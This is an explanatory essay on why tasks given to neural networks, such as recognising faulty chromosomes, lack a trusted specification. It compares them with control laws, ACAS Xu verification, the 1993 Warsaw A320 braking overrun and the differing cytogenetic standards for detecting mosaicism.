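# Why neural network tasks such as recognising faulty chromosomes lack a trusted specification

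## Specifications, neural networks and the chromosome example

A specification states what a system must do, and people judge the system against it. Engineers normally write one before they code safety-critical software, whose failure can injure or kill. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and its developers can seldom write a specification of the same kind. They usually have only a short instruction in ordinary language, such as "recognise faulty chromosomes", and a collection of examples that somebody has already judged.

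### What a specification is for

Developers, testers and certifiers all work from the same specification. The developer uses it to find out what to build, and the tester uses it to decide what counts as wrong. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* defines a class of defect as a deviation from the system specification, so without a specification the tester has no basis for calling a strange output a defect of this kind. The certifier, who often works for an outside body, treats the specification as the record of what the developer promised. Liability gives certifiers a reason to want that record to be exact. Paven (1996), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, a master's thesis prepared with the ship classification society Lloyd's Register, noted that the society could be liable if an application it had certified failed seriously under the conditions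 that the certificate covered.

Paven also gives an example of a well-formed requirement: at most one major failure per 100 million hours of operation. Its meaning leaves little room for argument, though it is doubtful that anyone could gather the evidence, since 100 million hours is more than 11,000 years. Some specifications go further and define the right output for every input. One example is a control law, a formula that computes a command to a machine from measured quantities.

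Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification. They validate it by checking that the specification, and the system built to it, serve the real need. Suppose a laboratory asks for a program to find abnormal cells, and the specification defines a normal human cell as one with 46 chromosomes. A programmer could write a flawless counting program and verify it completely, but it would still classify a cell as normal if it had 46 chromosomes and one of them was missing a piece. Further verification would not reveal this error because the program meets its specification, and the mistake is in the specification itself.

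In formal methods, developers write the specification in logic and prove that the design follows from it, but the proof cannot show that the specification itself is right. Harper observed that such methods concern "how to define a system, not what system to define" in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, a paper prompted by an e-mail debate among safety engineers in 2000. Every proof starts from axioms, he argued, and the statement of required behaviour is one of them.

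Somebody has to read the specification and decide whether to accept it. If it is written down, they can do this before there is any program to run. A trusted specification here means one that reviewers have examined on its own and accept as the standard for judging the system.

### How developers train a network

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into one or more output numbers. In the multi-layer perceptron, the most common kind in the 1990s, each of a set of "hidden" nodes multiplies the inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The output nodes then combine the hidden nodes' values in a similar way. For the chromosome task, the inputs might be the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the output a number between 0 and 1 that users read as the probability of a fault. Different weights make the same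 code compute a different function. With enough hidden nodes, as Paven explains, the network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes, so its behaviour depends almost entirely on how the developers arrive at the weights.

They arrive at them through labelled examples. A labelled example is an input paired with the output that someone has judged correct for it, here an image together with the verdict "faulty" or "normal". The examples that developers use to adjust the weights form the training set. Starting from random weights, they run the network on the training set and measure how far its outputs lie from the labels. Write yₙ for the network's output on the n-th example and tₙ for the label, with 1 for faulty and 0 for normal. A common measure of the total error is the cross-entropy:

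E = −Σₙ [ tₙ ln yₙ + (1 − tₙ) ln(1 − yₙ) ]

A confident wrong answer makes this sum large. An optimisation algorithm changes the weights slightly to reduce E, and repeats the step until E stops falling or the developers stop it. Nobody writes a rule about chromosomes. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) describes ordinary programming as deductive, because programmers write the rules down, and machine learning as inductive, because the rules come from the training data. Reading the code of a trained network therefore does not reveal its specification.

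A small error on the training set is weak evidence of success. Nabney, Paven and colleagues warn in *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* that a network which fits its training data perfectly has usually fitted the noise as well, and then performs poorly on new inputs. To detect this problem, called overfitting, developers keep some labelled examples (the test set) out of training and use them to estimate the error rate.

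The development team usually holds both sets, so *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2019) describes a further collection, "verification data", which people outside the team may use for assurance. The term slightly overstates what this check does, because verification in the older sense compares a system with a written statement of what it must do, whereas this check compares a network's outputs with more labels.

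### How a laboratory inspects chromosomes

Chromosomes are the long packages of DNA in a cell's nucleus. A human cell normally has 46 of them, in 23 pairs, and they are visible as separate bodies under an ordinary microscope only while the cell is dividing. Technicians therefore grow cells from a sample, such as blood, and add a chemical that halts division when the chromosomes are compact. They then spread the cells on a glass slide and stain them. The usual stain gives each chromosome light and dark bands in a pattern that differs from pair to pair.

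A camera on the microscope then records an image of a single cell. The chromosomes are scattered, often bent, and sometimes overlap. An analyst, now with the help of software, separates them and identifies each by its length, its bands and the position of its centromere, the point where it narrows. The analyst then arranges the full set in a standard order, with pairs 1 to 22 running roughly from longest to shortest and the sex chromosomes at the end. This arrangement is called the karyotype. The analyst uses it to judge whether the cell has the wrong number of chromosomes or a structural abnormality (a chromosome whose parts are missing, duplicated, inverted or moved), repeats the inspection on other cells from the same sample, and reports a verdict.

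Someone might want a neural network to recognise faulty chromosomes because the work is slow and visual, and a laboratory that has done it for years has an archive of labelled images. The task illustrates the specification problem well because people can do it well and teach it to others, but what they teach ("that band looks too thin") is far from a formula over pixels.

The lack of a trusted specification is typical of the tasks people give to neural networks. Nabney and colleagues advise developers to confine neural computing to problems where an efficient algorithmic solution is impossible or impractical, and they describe those problems as complex, poorly understood and imprecise. Paven likewise advises using an efficient algorithm where one exists. Developers who follow this advice will turn to a network mostly when nobody has managed to write the rule down. A missing specification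 is therefore almost a precondition for using a network, and it would be odd to treat it as an oversight.

### The argument from York

In *Safety critical neural networks*, Morgan and Austin (1995) treated the lack of a specification as central to the safety problem. They complained that engineers had no trusted techniques for using networks in safety-critical systems and no "rigid" way of specifying them, meaning one "not open to misinterpretation". Conventional software had formal methods, then fashionable in research, and informal methods that industry had used for years, but networks had no equivalent of either.

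They also found it "tempting to believe" that, if a rigid specification method did exist, it would be easier to prove that a network met its specification than to prove the same of ordinary software, because a network is simpler and suitable statistical methods are available. This is plausible, since an ordinary program can take an enormous number of paths through its branches and loops, while a feed-forward network (one without loops) carries out the same fixed sequence of arithmetic on every input. Nabney and colleagues later added that the software which trains and runs a network is the same from one application to the next. They compared it to a compiler, with the trained weights in the place of machine code, and saw no obstacle to certifying this software by existing methods.

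But certifying that software establishes only that the computer correctly evaluates whatever function the weights define, not that the function picks out faulty chromosomes. The appeal to simplicity is also weaker now. Paven described a typical training collection as fewer than 10,000 examples, and the networks were correspondingly small. Image-recognition networks now commonly have millions of weights, and proving even a modest property of one over a wide range of inputs can take a great deal of computation.

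Morgan and Austin also saw a difficulty with design. Engineers cope with a complex conventional system by dividing it into components and giving each its own requirements. A neural network can be one such component, but it is hard to divide further into useful parts because no one can write a sensible requirement for, say, the 40th hidden node.

Their most lasting point is that the problems people give to networks tend to have "ill-defined solutions with respect to formal descriptive techniques", so existing verification methods are unlikely to succeed and more complete testing may have to replace them. This is somewhat at odds with the hope of easy proofs. The two are consistent only if conformance would be easy to prove given a rigid specification, which these tasks probably will not have. Testing does not avoid the difficulty either, because a tester still has to know the right answer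 for every test case, and in the chromosome laboratory that answer is again an analyst's verdict.

In 1996 Bedford, Morgan and Austin followed this up with a list of requirements for a future certification standard, which Alexander and colleagues reproduce. Under such a standard, developers would have to follow a stated method for obtaining the network's high-level goals and take stated steps to ensure that the training data adequately represent those goals. A separate team would test whether the network had "learned the principles implicit in the training data" and investigate its behaviour over the whole input space. This is a sensible list of what a standard must settle, but the items on goals and data call for methods that somebody else would have to supply.

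### The Aston and Lloyd's Register project

Lloyd's Register faced the same problem as a certifier. According to Paven, it had provided certification since 1760, mostly for ships, and by the 1990s it also assessed software. Its staff saw neural networks moving from research into medical instruments, with pilot studies under way on naval vessels and car ignition. Its software safety group commissioned Aston University's Neural Computing Research Group to work out how to assess such systems in a planned three-year project. The motive was partly commercial, because the first society to offer such assessments would have an advantage over its competitors. The project was meant to produce guidelines for assessors who knew conventional software but had no training in neural networks.

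Paven's thesis covers the first year. Paven writes that there is "an absence of rigorous specification" for what a network does, and that most of the usual assessment methods therefore no longer cover every aspect of safety. Developers cannot write a detailed functional specification because they do not know the exact function they want the network to compute. The thesis from the second year, Fischer's *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (1997), contains the same remark, but in a background chapter that Fischer reused with Paven's permission, so it should not count as a second finding. Fischer's own work was on data quality and the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

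Paven still wanted developers to have a specification, and he listed the least it should contain. The list begins with a statement of the task in natural language, and his example is to recognise hand-written characters with an error probability of at most 1%. It also includes the type and range of each input, a definition of each output in ordinary language, the accuracy expected, and any output that could put the equipment into an unsafe state. The chromosome version of the task statement would be "recognise faulty chromosomes with an error probability of at most 1%". The figure does not make "faulty" any more exact, although it makes the sentence look much more like an engineering requirement. Somebody must still decide which chromosomes are faulty before anyone can count the errors.

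The project tried its guidelines on two real applications. Questar, developed at Oxford University with Oxford Instruments, tracked sleep from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. It is fairly similar to the chromosome task because it automates a specialist's work, taking about ten seconds to score a night's recording that a specialist needed an hour to score by hand. Nabney and colleagues report that its developers had tested it thoroughly, but had set its performance targets only at the end of the project, had never explicitly defined its users and scope, and had not asked clinicians how much worse one kind of misclassification would be than another. The other application was a network for engine management, still at an early stage, whose developers had named their core objectives but not ranked them.

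Nabney and colleagues were optimistic. They attributed the neglect to a young technology, a lack of standards and developers who were mostly academics, and they pointed out that plenty of conventional software is poorly specified too. They expected to validate and verify networks about as effectively as conventional software, given a methodical process and proper testing. Better discipline seems able to fix much of what they found wrong, since any team can set its targets early and write down who the users are. But they also accepted that a precise functional specification is not possible at the start of development. They proposed tightening the specification after the feasibility stage, which will produce firmer performance figures but won't define what counts as a faulty chromosome.

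Certification methods have developed more slowly than hoped. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, later found no analytical methods for certifying neural networks, so the networks mostly had advisory roles in safety-critical work. In 2024, a NASA report on learned components in aircraft still offered "preliminary suggestions" about what a certification process should include.

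### Two candidates

A developer who takes on the chromosome task therefore starts with two possible specifications: the instruction "recognise faulty chromosomes" and the set of labelled examples. Any reviewer can quickly read and agree with the instruction, but it does not determine whether a particular doubtful image shows a faulty chromosome. The labels cover every image in the collection, but not the new images that the laboratory will receive. Could reviewers examine either one on its own, as they would a written specification, and accept it as the standard for judging the network?

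## How a control law is specified and checked

A control law is a specification that reviewers really can examine on its own, so it makes a useful yardstick for the instruction and the labels. Suppose a motor has to hold a shaft at a chosen speed. Ten times a second, a small program reads the speed, subtracts it from the target to get the error e, and sends the motor a command u in volts. Engineers often use a proportional-integral controller for this kind of job. It adds a term proportional to the present error and a term proportional to the sum of all the errors so far, so even a small error produces a growing correction if it persists:

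u = Kp·e + Ki·T·(sum of errors)

Kp and Ki are fixed numbers called gains, T is the time between readings, and the sum includes the present error. The specification also limits the command to between −10 and +10 volts, so if the formula gives 12, the program must send 10.

### Working out the right command

Let Kp = 2, Ki = 0.5 and T = 0.1, and let the sum start at zero. If the first error is 1.0, the command is 2 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 2.05. If the next error is 0.8, the sum is 1.8 and the command is 2 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1.8 = 1.69. With a tolerance of 0.01, a program that returns 1.75 for the second command is wrong. A tester can see this without any experience with motors, and two testers who disagree can redo the arithmetic.

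The formula also gives the right command for error sequences that nobody has thought of. A tester can generate a million of them at random and have a second, independently written program compute the right answers. Testers call such a source of answers an oracle. An oracle is particularly useful for catching mistakes that look harmless. Suppose a programmer forgets to keep the running sum and uses the present error in both terms. The first command is still 2.05, but the second is 1.64, so checking the first command misses the fault and checking the second reveals it.

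Goodloe states this generally in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. ψ stands for the conditions that hold at the start, and φ for the requirements. A program is correct if, whenever it starts with ψ true, it finishes with φ true. For the controller, ψ is that the readings are numbers within the sensor's range, and φ is that the command is within 0.01 of the formula's value. Since φ defines which outputs are acceptable, anyone can deduce which are unacceptable.

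### Tracing requirements to code and tests

Under the DO-178C guidelines, makers of airliner software must trace each requirement through the design to the code and the tests. For the controller, an engineer might number the formula as requirement 1, the limits as requirement 2 and the starting value of the sum as requirement 3, then list the lines of code and the tests that belong to each. The engineer can also use the list to find code that belongs to no requirement, which is either unnecessary or a sign that somebody forgot to write a requirement down.

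The engineers then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must make every decision in the code come out both ways, make every condition within a decision take both values, and show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself. Code that the tests never reach may have no requirement behind it, so measuring coverage is one way to look for unintended behaviour.

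An assessor can trace little in a trained network because its individual nodes have no requirements. Coverage does not help much either. Goodloe notes that testers can easily activate every node but learn little from doing so, since a network's code contains hardly any branches.

### Finding mistakes before there is any code

Reviewers can also look for gaps in the control law before anyone has programmed it. This one does not specify what happens to the sum of errors while the command is at its limit. Suppose something jams the shaft for ten seconds and the error stays at 6. The formula gives more than 10 throughout, so the command stays at its limit of 10. The shaft then comes free and runs slightly too fast, with an error of −1. If the program kept adding errors during the jam, the sum is now 599, the formula gives 27.95 and the motor still receives +10 volts, although it should be slowing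 down. If the program stopped adding errors while the command was at its limit, the command is now −2.05. Both programs satisfy the specification as written, but they push the motor in opposite directions. Once a reviewer has noticed the gap, adding one sentence to the specification fixes it.

Engineers can find contradictions in the same way, by hand. Suppose another engineer adds a requirement that the command never change by more than 0.2 volts between readings. The two commands in the worked example, 2.05 and 1.69, differ by 0.36, so no program can meet both requirements.

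Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* takes the description of the airliner's brakes in the pilots' manual and redraws it as formal diagrams, with a node for each state of the system and an arrow for each event that changes the state. Ladkin went through every pair of states and worked out what could take the system from one to the other. According to the manual, the anti-skid system operates during normal braking, but it also switches off below 20 knots, so he had to add a state of normal braking without anti-skid. He also found different terms for the same condition, and incorrect mathematics in the description of one crucial quantity. He found these defects without running any code, though Airbus's own engineering specification may not have had them, since he worked only from the text for pilots.

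### Proving how the motor will behave

The owner of the motor does not care about the number 1.69. The owner wants the shaft to settle at the target speed, preferably without racing past it first. Engineers can prove that it will, provided they also write down how the motor responds. Suppose that each new speed is 0.9 times the old speed plus 0.1 times the command, and that the shaft starts at rest with a target of 1. The first command, 2.05, raises the speed to 0.205 and leaves an error of 0.795, close to the 0.8 used above. Combining the motor's equation with the control law gives a rule for all the later errors, where eₖ is the error at reading k:

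eₖ₊₂ = 1.695·eₖ₊₁ − 0.7·eₖ

The solution, with rounded figures, is

eₖ = 0.306 × 0.983ᵏ + 0.694 × 0.712ᵏ

Both 0.983 and 0.712 are less than 1, so the error shrinks towards zero and the loop is stable. Both terms are positive, so the error never becomes negative and the shaft never overshoots its target. The largest command is 2.05 volts, so the command never reaches its limits. If the requirement was to keep the overshoot below 5%, the engineers have shown that the design meets it at every reading, which they could not have shown with any finite number of tests.

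The proof depends on the motor's equation as well as on the control law. If the real motor responds to the command more than about 9.4 times as strongly as the equation predicts, the loop becomes unstable and the speed swings further from the target with each correction, even though the program still computes every command to within 0.01. More generally, Harper says that stability proofs hold only while outside disturbances stay within certain bounds.

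### A network with a precise reference

Some neural networks can have precise specifications, including those built for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its designers modelled how two aircraft move when they meet, and assigned penalties to collisions and unnecessary manoeuvres. A computer then calculated a large table that, for each combination of distance, direction, speed and a few other quantities, scores five pieces of advice: no action needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system looks up the current situation and gives the advice with the best score.

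The table took up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's computer, so engineers trained 45 small networks to reproduce its scores in under three megabytes. The networks learned from examples in the usual way, but the labels came from a calculation. Anyone who doubts an output can check it against the entry in the table, much as the tester of the motor controller redoes the sum.

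Engineers could also write down properties that the networks must have over whole ranges of situations. One was that the score for "no action needed" must stay within a fixed bound whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues described a program of that name that checks such properties. Each hidden node in these networks outputs zero or its weighted sum, whichever is larger. Once the program has fixed which nodes output zero, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic, which a computer can solve exactly. With 300 hidden nodes there are too many combinations to try one by one, so Reluplex considers cases separately only when it has to. It proved some of the properties, ran out of time on others, and found inputs for which a network violated a property. In 2018 Wang and colleagues reported that their program ReluVal took less than four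 hours to prove a property on which Reluplex had run for more than five days without an answer.

These proofs covered the advice in a single situation, but the system is meant to keep aircraft apart over a whole encounter. In 2022 Bak and Tran studied the early ACAS Xu networks together with the motion of the aircraft. Even under generous assumptions, including perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line, they found encounters that ended in a collision. The networks' failure is clear without relying on anyone's opinion, because a collision between two aircraft is easy to define.

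Goodloe uses ACAS Xu to argue that existing assurance methods could handle learned components where engineers already know how to build the system conventionally, since they can then write the specification. Ladkin (2018), in *AI and safety*, a mailing-list message, was a little more cautious about networks in flight control. He thought that a network whose weights no longer change might be acceptable if engineers can find a suitable Lyapunov function (a quantity that provably keeps falling, which shows that the system settles), but he ruled out networks that keep learning in flight. This is an expert's passing opinion and weaker evidence than the ACAS Xu proofs, but it supports the same conclusion.

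The obstacle in the chromosome laboratory therefore seems to lie mainly in the task, since even a much faster verification tool would need a specification to check the network against. The ACAS Xu designers could compute their table from equations of motion and stated penalties, but nobody has anything comparable for computing whether a chromosome in an image is faulty.

### The overrun at Warsaw

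A precise specification can still be wrong. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, and the crew could not get its braking systems to work for about nine seconds after the first wheels touched the ground. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

The A320 slows down with wheel brakes, thrust reversers that redirect the engines' exhaust forwards, and ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift and so put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Spoilers or reversers that deploy fully in the air can cause a crash. The FAA's *Unwanted In-Flight Thrust Reversal of Turbojet Thrust Reversers* (2024) gives guidance on the danger from reversers. The A320's logic therefore kept both systems locked until the aircraft was on the ground. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation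 Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions. If the crew had selected the spoilers, they would extend when both main landing gear legs were compressed or when the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers could deploy only when both legs were compressed. Compressing a leg took a load of at least 6,300 kg.

These rules are as definite as the motor's control law. A tester who applied the coverage measure described above to the spoiler rule could use four tests:

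| Crew has selected spoilers | Both legs compressed | Both sides above 72 knots | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Extend |
| No | Yes | No | Stay retracted |
| Yes | No | Yes | Extend |
| Yes | No | No | Stay retracted |

The last row describes the aircraft at Warsaw. The crew had been told to expect wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and came in fast. They also had a strong tailwind and banked to the right against a crosswind. The right main gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the left gear did not register contact until 1,525 metres. Until then the spoilers stayed retracted, as the rule required, so the test in the last row would have passed. Ladkin recommends giving a sensed quantity a different name from the real one. The distinction mattered here because the rule used leg compression and wheel speed as a stand-in for "the aircraft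 has landed", and the stand-in was wrong for nine seconds.

Harper nevertheless concluded that "there was no flaw in the system design". He said the brakes stayed off because the weight on the wheels was uneven, and braking then could have sent the aircraft off the side of the runway. He thought delaying the brakes was correct, since the pilots could still have taken off again. He blamed the accident mainly on air traffic control, which had given the crew the wrong wind information.

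This is a fair warning against judging a design by one bad outcome, but its details are unreliable. Harper acknowledged that he relied on internet material and his memory of press reports. According to the Main Commission, the weight condition did not apply to the wheel brakes. They worked only once the wheels had spun up, and the tyres were probably sliding on a film of water. (The Commission's report is inconsistent about the speed required.) Harper's argument about veering off the runway therefore defends a lock that the wheel brakes apparently did not have. It does not explain why the spoilers, which would have pressed the wheels onto the runway, had to be delayed as well.

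The Commission blamed the crew's decisions. The crew had landed with a tailwind well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit and had not gone around when they still could. But the Commission also found that design features had limited their use of the brakes and that they could not override the lock in an emergency. It asked Airbus to study whether crews should be able to.

In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, Leyman (1996) tried to quantify the causes of the overrun. He had worked on the A320's landing gear and filled in some of the aerodynamic values from experience. He calculated that the aircraft needed 3,160 metres to stop and had 2,830. A different rule, which released the spoilers and reversers once one main leg and the nose leg were down, would by itself have reduced the stopping distance to 2,745 metres, 85 metres less than was available. A dry enough runway or a slower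 approach would also have prevented the overrun. Leyman did not think it useful to single out one cause.

According to Leyman, the locking rule stopped working at 23 knots above the normal approach speed, because the wings then still carried most of the aircraft's weight and the legs could not compress even in a level landing. Lufthansa's manual let pilots add up to 20 knots when they expected wind shear, which left a margin of only 3 knots in gusty weather. Airbus's own manual allowed 15. The Warsaw aircraft was 29 knots too fast as it came over the runway, so it exceeded all three limits. Even so, an engineer with the lift data and the airline's manual could have worked out the 3-knot margin before the accident.

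Ladkin suggested soon after the accident that the requirements in the specification might have been at fault. He also records a disagreement between Leyman and Peter Mellor, a software safety specialist. Mellor held that if a system behaves undesirably, its design is faulty. Leyman replied that designers cannot allow for every way in which pilots might exceed an aircraft's limits. Leyman is surely right that there has to be a boundary somewhere, but Lufthansa's pilots were allowed to fly very close to this one, so it is hard to regard the rule as entirely sound. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) treat the braking logic as only one of many necessary causes. They point out that the official list of causes omitted the embankment and the runway surface, although the body of the report described both.

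### What a trusted specification promises

A program can therefore meet its specification and still be unsafe. Matthew Squair recalled the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's advice to judge safety against what people want, because the specification can always be wrong. Alexander (2018), continuing the exchange in *AI and safety*, added that the problem is not confined to machine learning, or even to software. Reviewers who trust a specification may have overlooked something, as the reviewers of the A320's braking rules arguably did, and the specification may rest on assumptions about the world that later fail.

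Reviewers still get a fixed standard that they can criticise and repair. After the Warsaw accident, investigators could identify the condition that had stopped the spoilers from deploying, and Leyman could replace it with another and calculate the result. He had heard informally that Airbus later changed the logic to remove some of the lift immediately on touchdown. Engineers can test such a change against a new written rule, and others can argue about whether the new rule is better.

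If a network classifies a faulty chromosome as normal, the laboratory can add the image to the training set and retrain the network. This may well help, but there is no written condition that anyone can identify as wrong.

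## What the instruction "recognise faulty chromosomes" leaves undecided

An engineer trying to supply the missing condition would have to start by questioning the laboratory's staff. They can answer most of the questions, and professional bodies have put some of the answers in writing, but competent laboratories answer several of the questions differently. Nobody has written down, in a form a programmer could use, how to tell from the image that a band is missing.

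### One chromosome, one cell or one patient

The engineer first has to know what the network will receive. A network that receives one chromosome at a time cannot recognise Down syndrome, which usually results from a third copy of chromosome 21, because each copy looks normal. It needs an image of the whole cell. An image of one cell is still not enough if the patient has mosaicism, in which only some cells are abnormal, because the verdict "normal" could be correct for that cell but wrong for the patient.

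If an archive holds one diagnosis per patient, a developer who attaches it to every image from that patient will produce contradictory labels. The normal cells of mosaic patients will be labelled "faulty" in the training set, although they look the same as cells from healthy people.

### Which faults count

Besides a wrong number of chromosomes, the engineer has to consider four structural abnormalities: deletions, duplications, inversions (a piece is the wrong way round) and translocations (a piece has moved to another chromosome). In a balanced translocation, two chromosomes have swapped pieces and nothing is lost. The carrier is usually healthy but has a higher risk of miscarriages and of having children with too much of one piece and too little of another. Whether a balanced translocation counts as a fault depends on why the doctor sent the sample. If a couple has had repeated miscarriages,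 it may be what the laboratory is looking for.

The engineer cannot count every visible departure from the standard pattern as a fault either. *European guidelines for constitutional cytogenomic analysis* (Silva, de Leeuw and colleagues, 2018) lists variants that people inherit without harm, including a particular inversion of chromosome 9 and differences in the size of certain regions of tightly packed DNA. Laboratories should note known harmless variants only in their own records and leave them out of the report, to avoid confusing doctors who are not specialists. An archive labelled from reports would therefore show the chromosome 9 inversion as normal and most other inversions as faulty.

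Silva and colleagues recommend reporting "unknown significance" for an anomaly that nobody has linked to a medical condition. The right output for the same image can therefore change when geneticists publish new findings.

The instruction also doesn't say how large a change must be to count as a fault. According to Silva and colleagues, microscope inspection reveals changes of about 5 to 10 million DNA letters or more. A microarray, which measures the amount of DNA at many points along the chromosomes, reveals gains and losses as small as 20,000 to 200,000 letters but misses balanced rearrangements. A patient can be abnormal by one method and normal by the other. The Canadian College of Medical Geneticists' guidelines (CCMG, 2021) recommend microarrays as the first test for unexplained developmental delay and multiple congenital anomalies. A network trained on labels from those tests would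 have to find deletions that its images do not show.

### Which images are good enough

Chromosome specialists grade an image by how many bands they can distinguish across one set of chromosomes. Silva and colleagues set a minimum that depends on the question. Fewer than 300 bands are enough to confirm a wrong number of chromosomes, but a laboratory needs 550 to report a routine sample taken after birth as normal. A poor image may therefore be good enough to report a fault but not to rule one out. If a network outputs only the probability of a fault, its users cannot tell a doubtful chromosome from a poor image.

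Someone also has to decide when the network should decline to answer. If a laboratory cannot reach the minimum quality and finds nothing wrong, Silva and colleagues tell it to qualify the report without encouraging a second invasive procedure that the patient does not clinically need. During pregnancy, declining to answer can mean putting another needle into the womb to get a new sample.

Grading the image also takes judgement. CCMG recommends a formal method, but warns that cytogeneticists and laboratories can differ widely even when they use the same reference. It concludes that each laboratory has to set its own standard, so laboratories may apply a requirement such as "at least 550 bands" differently.

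Analysts leave out broken cells, and if a chromosome overlaps another, they examine that pair again in a different cell. A network that receives a single image cannot check another cell.

Artefacts are harder, because cells can change while they grow in the laboratory. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics' *Standards and Guidelines for Clinical Genetics Laboratories* (2018) uses the term pseudomosaicism for abnormal cells that arose in the culture and do not represent the patient. An extra chromosome that appeared in the culture can look exactly like one the patient was born with, so laboratories grow separate cultures from the same sample and compare them. The laboratory in *Prenatal Diagnosis of Chromosomal Mosaicism in Over 18,000 Pregnancies* diagnosed mosaicism only if at least two cells had the same abnormality in two independent cultures. Silva and colleagues say the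 distinction is not always easy and advise analysts to also consider why the patient was referred. Two identical images can therefore need different classifications, which a network cannot give if the pixels are its only input.

### How many cells to count

The mosaicism problem is easy to quantify. Let p be the fraction of the patient's cells that are abnormal, and suppose that an analyst examines n cells chosen independently and recognises every abnormal one. The chance that all n are normal is

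(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.14 and n = 20, this is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. With n = 10 it is about 22%. So even an analyst who makes no mistakes can reach different verdicts on the same patient depending on n, which the instruction does not specify.

The instruction also leaves open how many cells must be abnormal before a sample counts as faulty. ACMG requires at least two cells with the same extra chromosome or structural abnormality before a laboratory treats them as a distinct population. It requires three if the cells have lost a chromosome, presumably because a cell can easily lose one during preparation. If 14% of cells are abnormal, the chance of finding fewer than two in a sample of 20 is about 21%, and fewer than three about 45%.

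The standards disagree on how many cells to examine. The table below compares the documents already mentioned with the New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2020). The percentages are the chance of seeing no abnormal cells when p = 0.14.

| Standard | Minimum for a routine blood sample | Chance of seeing none | Minimum when mosaicism is in question | Chance of seeing none |
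|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCMG | 10 | 22% | 25 to 50 | 2.3% to 0.05% |
| ACMG | 20 | 5% | mostly left to the laboratory's director | – |
| Silva and colleagues | 2 | 74% | 30 | 1.1% |
| New York State Department of Health | 20 | 5% | 50 | 0.05% |

The European figure of 2 covers only the cells that the analyst examines completely, band by band. In practice analysts look at more cells to resolve overlaps, and a routine study does not try to exclude mosaicism, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. But a developer who trains a network on "normal" verdicts from several countries will be combining labels that mean different things.

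The formula assumes that the cells are independent, an assumption Hook (1977) discussed when publishing tables based on the formula in *Exclusion of chromosomal mosaicism*. Cells that have grown for a long time form colonies of close relatives, so 20 cells from one colony provide much less information than 20 from separate colonies. For such cultures, Hook recommended counting colonies. The formula seems to work reasonably well in practice. In *Detecting Genetic Mosaicism in Cultures of Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, researchers mixed normal cells with a known share of abnormal ones, from 1% to 28%, and counted up to 100 cells per sample. Their counts of abnormal cells were mostly within the predicted limits, although some were higher than predicted when the true share exceeded 13%.

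Laboratories usually count further when they see one suspicious cell. Caudill, Van Dyke and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating current policy for detecting mosaicism in amniotic fluid cultures*, analysed a two-stage rule of this kind. The analyst counts K cells and stops if they all match. If one differs, the analyst continues to a total of M cells and looks for a second one like it. When abnormal cells are the minority, the chance of missing the mosaicism is approximately

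(1 − p)ᴷ + K·p·(1 − p)ᴹ⁻¹

The first term covers samples with no abnormal cell among the first K. The second covers those with exactly one among the first K and none afterwards. With K = 15, M = 30 and p = 0.14, the terms are 10.4% and 2.6%, so the laboratory misses about 13% of such patients.

Caudill and colleagues then applied their method to 442 mosaic cases that 26 laboratories had found. They estimated that the true number was 511, which means about 14% had gone undetected. Where the minority cells made up 10% or less, the estimate was 44%. These figures depend on every laboratory having followed the 15-cell rule, which 20 of the cases evidently did not fit. Analysts also tended to count more cells when the abnormal ones were in the minority than when the normal ones were. The written rule made no such distinction, so the laboratories were partly following habit.

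Once the cells are counted, someone has to decide what share of abnormal cells is enough to report. *Detection and Clinical Significance of Chromosomal Mosaicism in Prenatal Diagnosis* (Pei, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shenzhen that examines at least 20 cells, extends this to 100 if it suspects mosaicism, and reports any share of 3% or more. The laboratory found mosaicism in 0.92% of its amniotic fluid samples, more than other studies had, and the researchers think the low threshold is the likely reason. Of its 79 mosaic cases, 15 had less than 10% abnormal cells, which some guidelines treat as normal variation or an artefact. With a threshold of 10%, the laboratory would have reported about a fifth fewer cases from the same cells.

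*Impact of low-level sex chromosome mosaicism (<10%) on clinical outcomes* uses a threshold of 10% and notes that, even with 100 cells, a patient whose true share of abnormal cells is 8% or 9% may fall on either side of it. If the true share is 9%, the chance of finding ten or more abnormal cells in 100 is about 41%.

### What the errors cost

A network's output is a probability P, and someone has to choose the value at which the laboratory reports a fault. Let M be the cost of missing a real fault and F the cost of a false alarm. Calling the sample normal has an expected cost of P·M, and calling it faulty has an expected cost of (1 − P)·F. It is therefore better to report a fault when

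P > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a chromosome should be flagged when the probability that it is faulty exceeds 0.1. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. The images contain no information about how bad each error is, so a clinician has to supply it. The developers of the Questar sleep monitor neglected to ask about this, among other things.

The consequences can be very serious in pregnancy. Pei and colleagues knew the outcome of 70 pregnancies in which the fetus probably had mosaicism, and 40 of them were terminated, including all ten with an extra chromosome 21 in some cells. They found no clear relation between the share of abnormal cells and the decision to terminate. A result just above the reporting threshold can therefore have the same consequences as one far above it.

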